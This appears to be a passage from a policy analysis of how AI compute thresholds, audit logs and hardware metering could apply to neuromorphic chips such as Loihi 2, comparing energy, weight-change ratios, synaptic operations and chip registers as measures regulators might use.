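Energy per inference is a good measure of efficiency but a poor substitute for a compute threshold. Kashif and colleagues cite 0.0025 millijoules for recognising a handwritten digit on Loihi 2, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. If both chips give the same answers, the difference in energy does not show which system is more capable or more dangerous. A regulator who treated low energy use as a sign of low risk would repeat the mistake that Kashif and colleagues want to correct.

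Providers of general-purpose models already have to document energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. Publishing comparable figures for small devices would help buyers and might reduce electricity use, but an auditor could not learn from those figures how a network behaves.

The weight-change ratio is closer to what an auditor needs. A provider could include a limit on it among the changes planned in advance under Article 43, and an auditor could see from the log whether learning was on when it should have been off. However, the ratio measures how many weights changed, which may be a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed. The object recogniser has 384,000 learnable weights and stores each new example in 1,280 of them. Learning a new object gives a ratio of only 0.33 per cent, so an alarm set at 1 per cent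 would miss it. Many weights could also change by one tiny step without affecting any answer.

Other changes would not appear in the log. Drift in phase-change memory alters every weight without any learning rule, so the ratio would stay at zero. Loading a new weight file would also bypass the learning rule, although Kashif and colleagues suggest that the ratio could reveal tampering. In the Pennsylvania circuit, all the weights can change whenever learning is on, so the ratio would be close to 1 regardless of what the circuit learned.

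A checksum is a better way to detect tampering on a digital chip with learning turned off. For a learning chip, an auditor could combine the ratio with the size of the changes and a short set of fixed tests. Kashif and colleagues say that many chips can raise the necessary flags but name none, so some designs may need new circuitry.

The proposed energy ceiling has a weakness similar to that of energy per inference, because a more efficient chip can do more work before reaching it. Protected audit logs are more promising, but small devices are hard to secure when their owners can open them. Ansari warns that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of embedded processors.

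### Metering the chips themselves

Regulators rely on developers to report how much computation they used. Several researchers have proposed hardware that could check those reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that measures its own activity and signs the result with a secret key, so an inspector can confirm which chip produced it. The paper also describes licences that expire after a set amount of computation.

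Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. The first would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. On an H100, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors. The second would place a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. The third and cheapest would adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could alter the readings through the chip's firmware. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it.

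Many of these proposals depend on counting arithmetic operations or clock cycles, which causes problems on neuromorphic hardware. Loihi 2 has no common clock, and a phase-change grid multiplies with currents. One method recognises AI workloads by their share of multiply-and-add instructions, so it could miss workloads on a spiking chip that only adds. The table shows what a meter could count instead.

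| Quantity | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Count the messages that neurons send | One spike may reach a single neuron or thousands |
| Synaptic operations | Use counters like those in Loihi 2's cores | The total depends on how many silent neurons the chip skips |
| Energy | Meter the power supply | Efficient chips use less for the same training |
| Chips | Keep a register of owners and locations | It does not show what the chips are doing |

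For digital spiking chips, synaptic operations are probably the closest equivalent to the operations counted toward the present threshold. A regulator could count each one as two ordinary operations, but would also need a rule for skipped work. If only a tenth of a network's neurons fire at each step, a GPU may still calculate all the connections, while an event-driven chip calculates a tenth of them. The same training run could then total 2 × 10²⁵ operations on the GPU and 2 × 10²⁴ on the spiking chip, on opposite sides of the threshold.

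For a phase-change chip, a meter could count how often each grid is used and multiply by the number of operations per use. One use of a 512 by 512 grid would count as 524,288 operations, with one multiplication and one addition for each cell. This works less well for a circuit like Pennsylvania's, whose voltages change continuously, leaving no natural unit to count.

Energy is easier to measure on any hardware, but regulators would have to convert it into an amount of computation. An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 5 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁵ operations. If regulators set the limit at that amount of energy, a developer with chips ten times as efficient could perform 10²⁶ operations before reaching it. Regulators would also miss small machines if they monitored power. Ansari puts the energy used to train the language model BLOOM at about 3,600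 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 60 times what Hala Point would use at full power.

A rule that counts chips does not have to define an operation. O'Gara and colleagues propose ways to verify how many AI chips are connected in a cluster, and Ansari considers a register of advanced chips feasible in the near term. Such a register is practical partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. Many neuromorphic chips do not need those factories. BrainScaleS-2 uses a 65-nanometre process and the original SpiNNaker a 130-nanometre one, so many more manufacturers could produce similar chips. A register might therefore have to cover large neuromorphic machines instead of individual chips. That would be easy today, because there are few such machines and Intel lends out Loihi 2 hardware instead of selling it.
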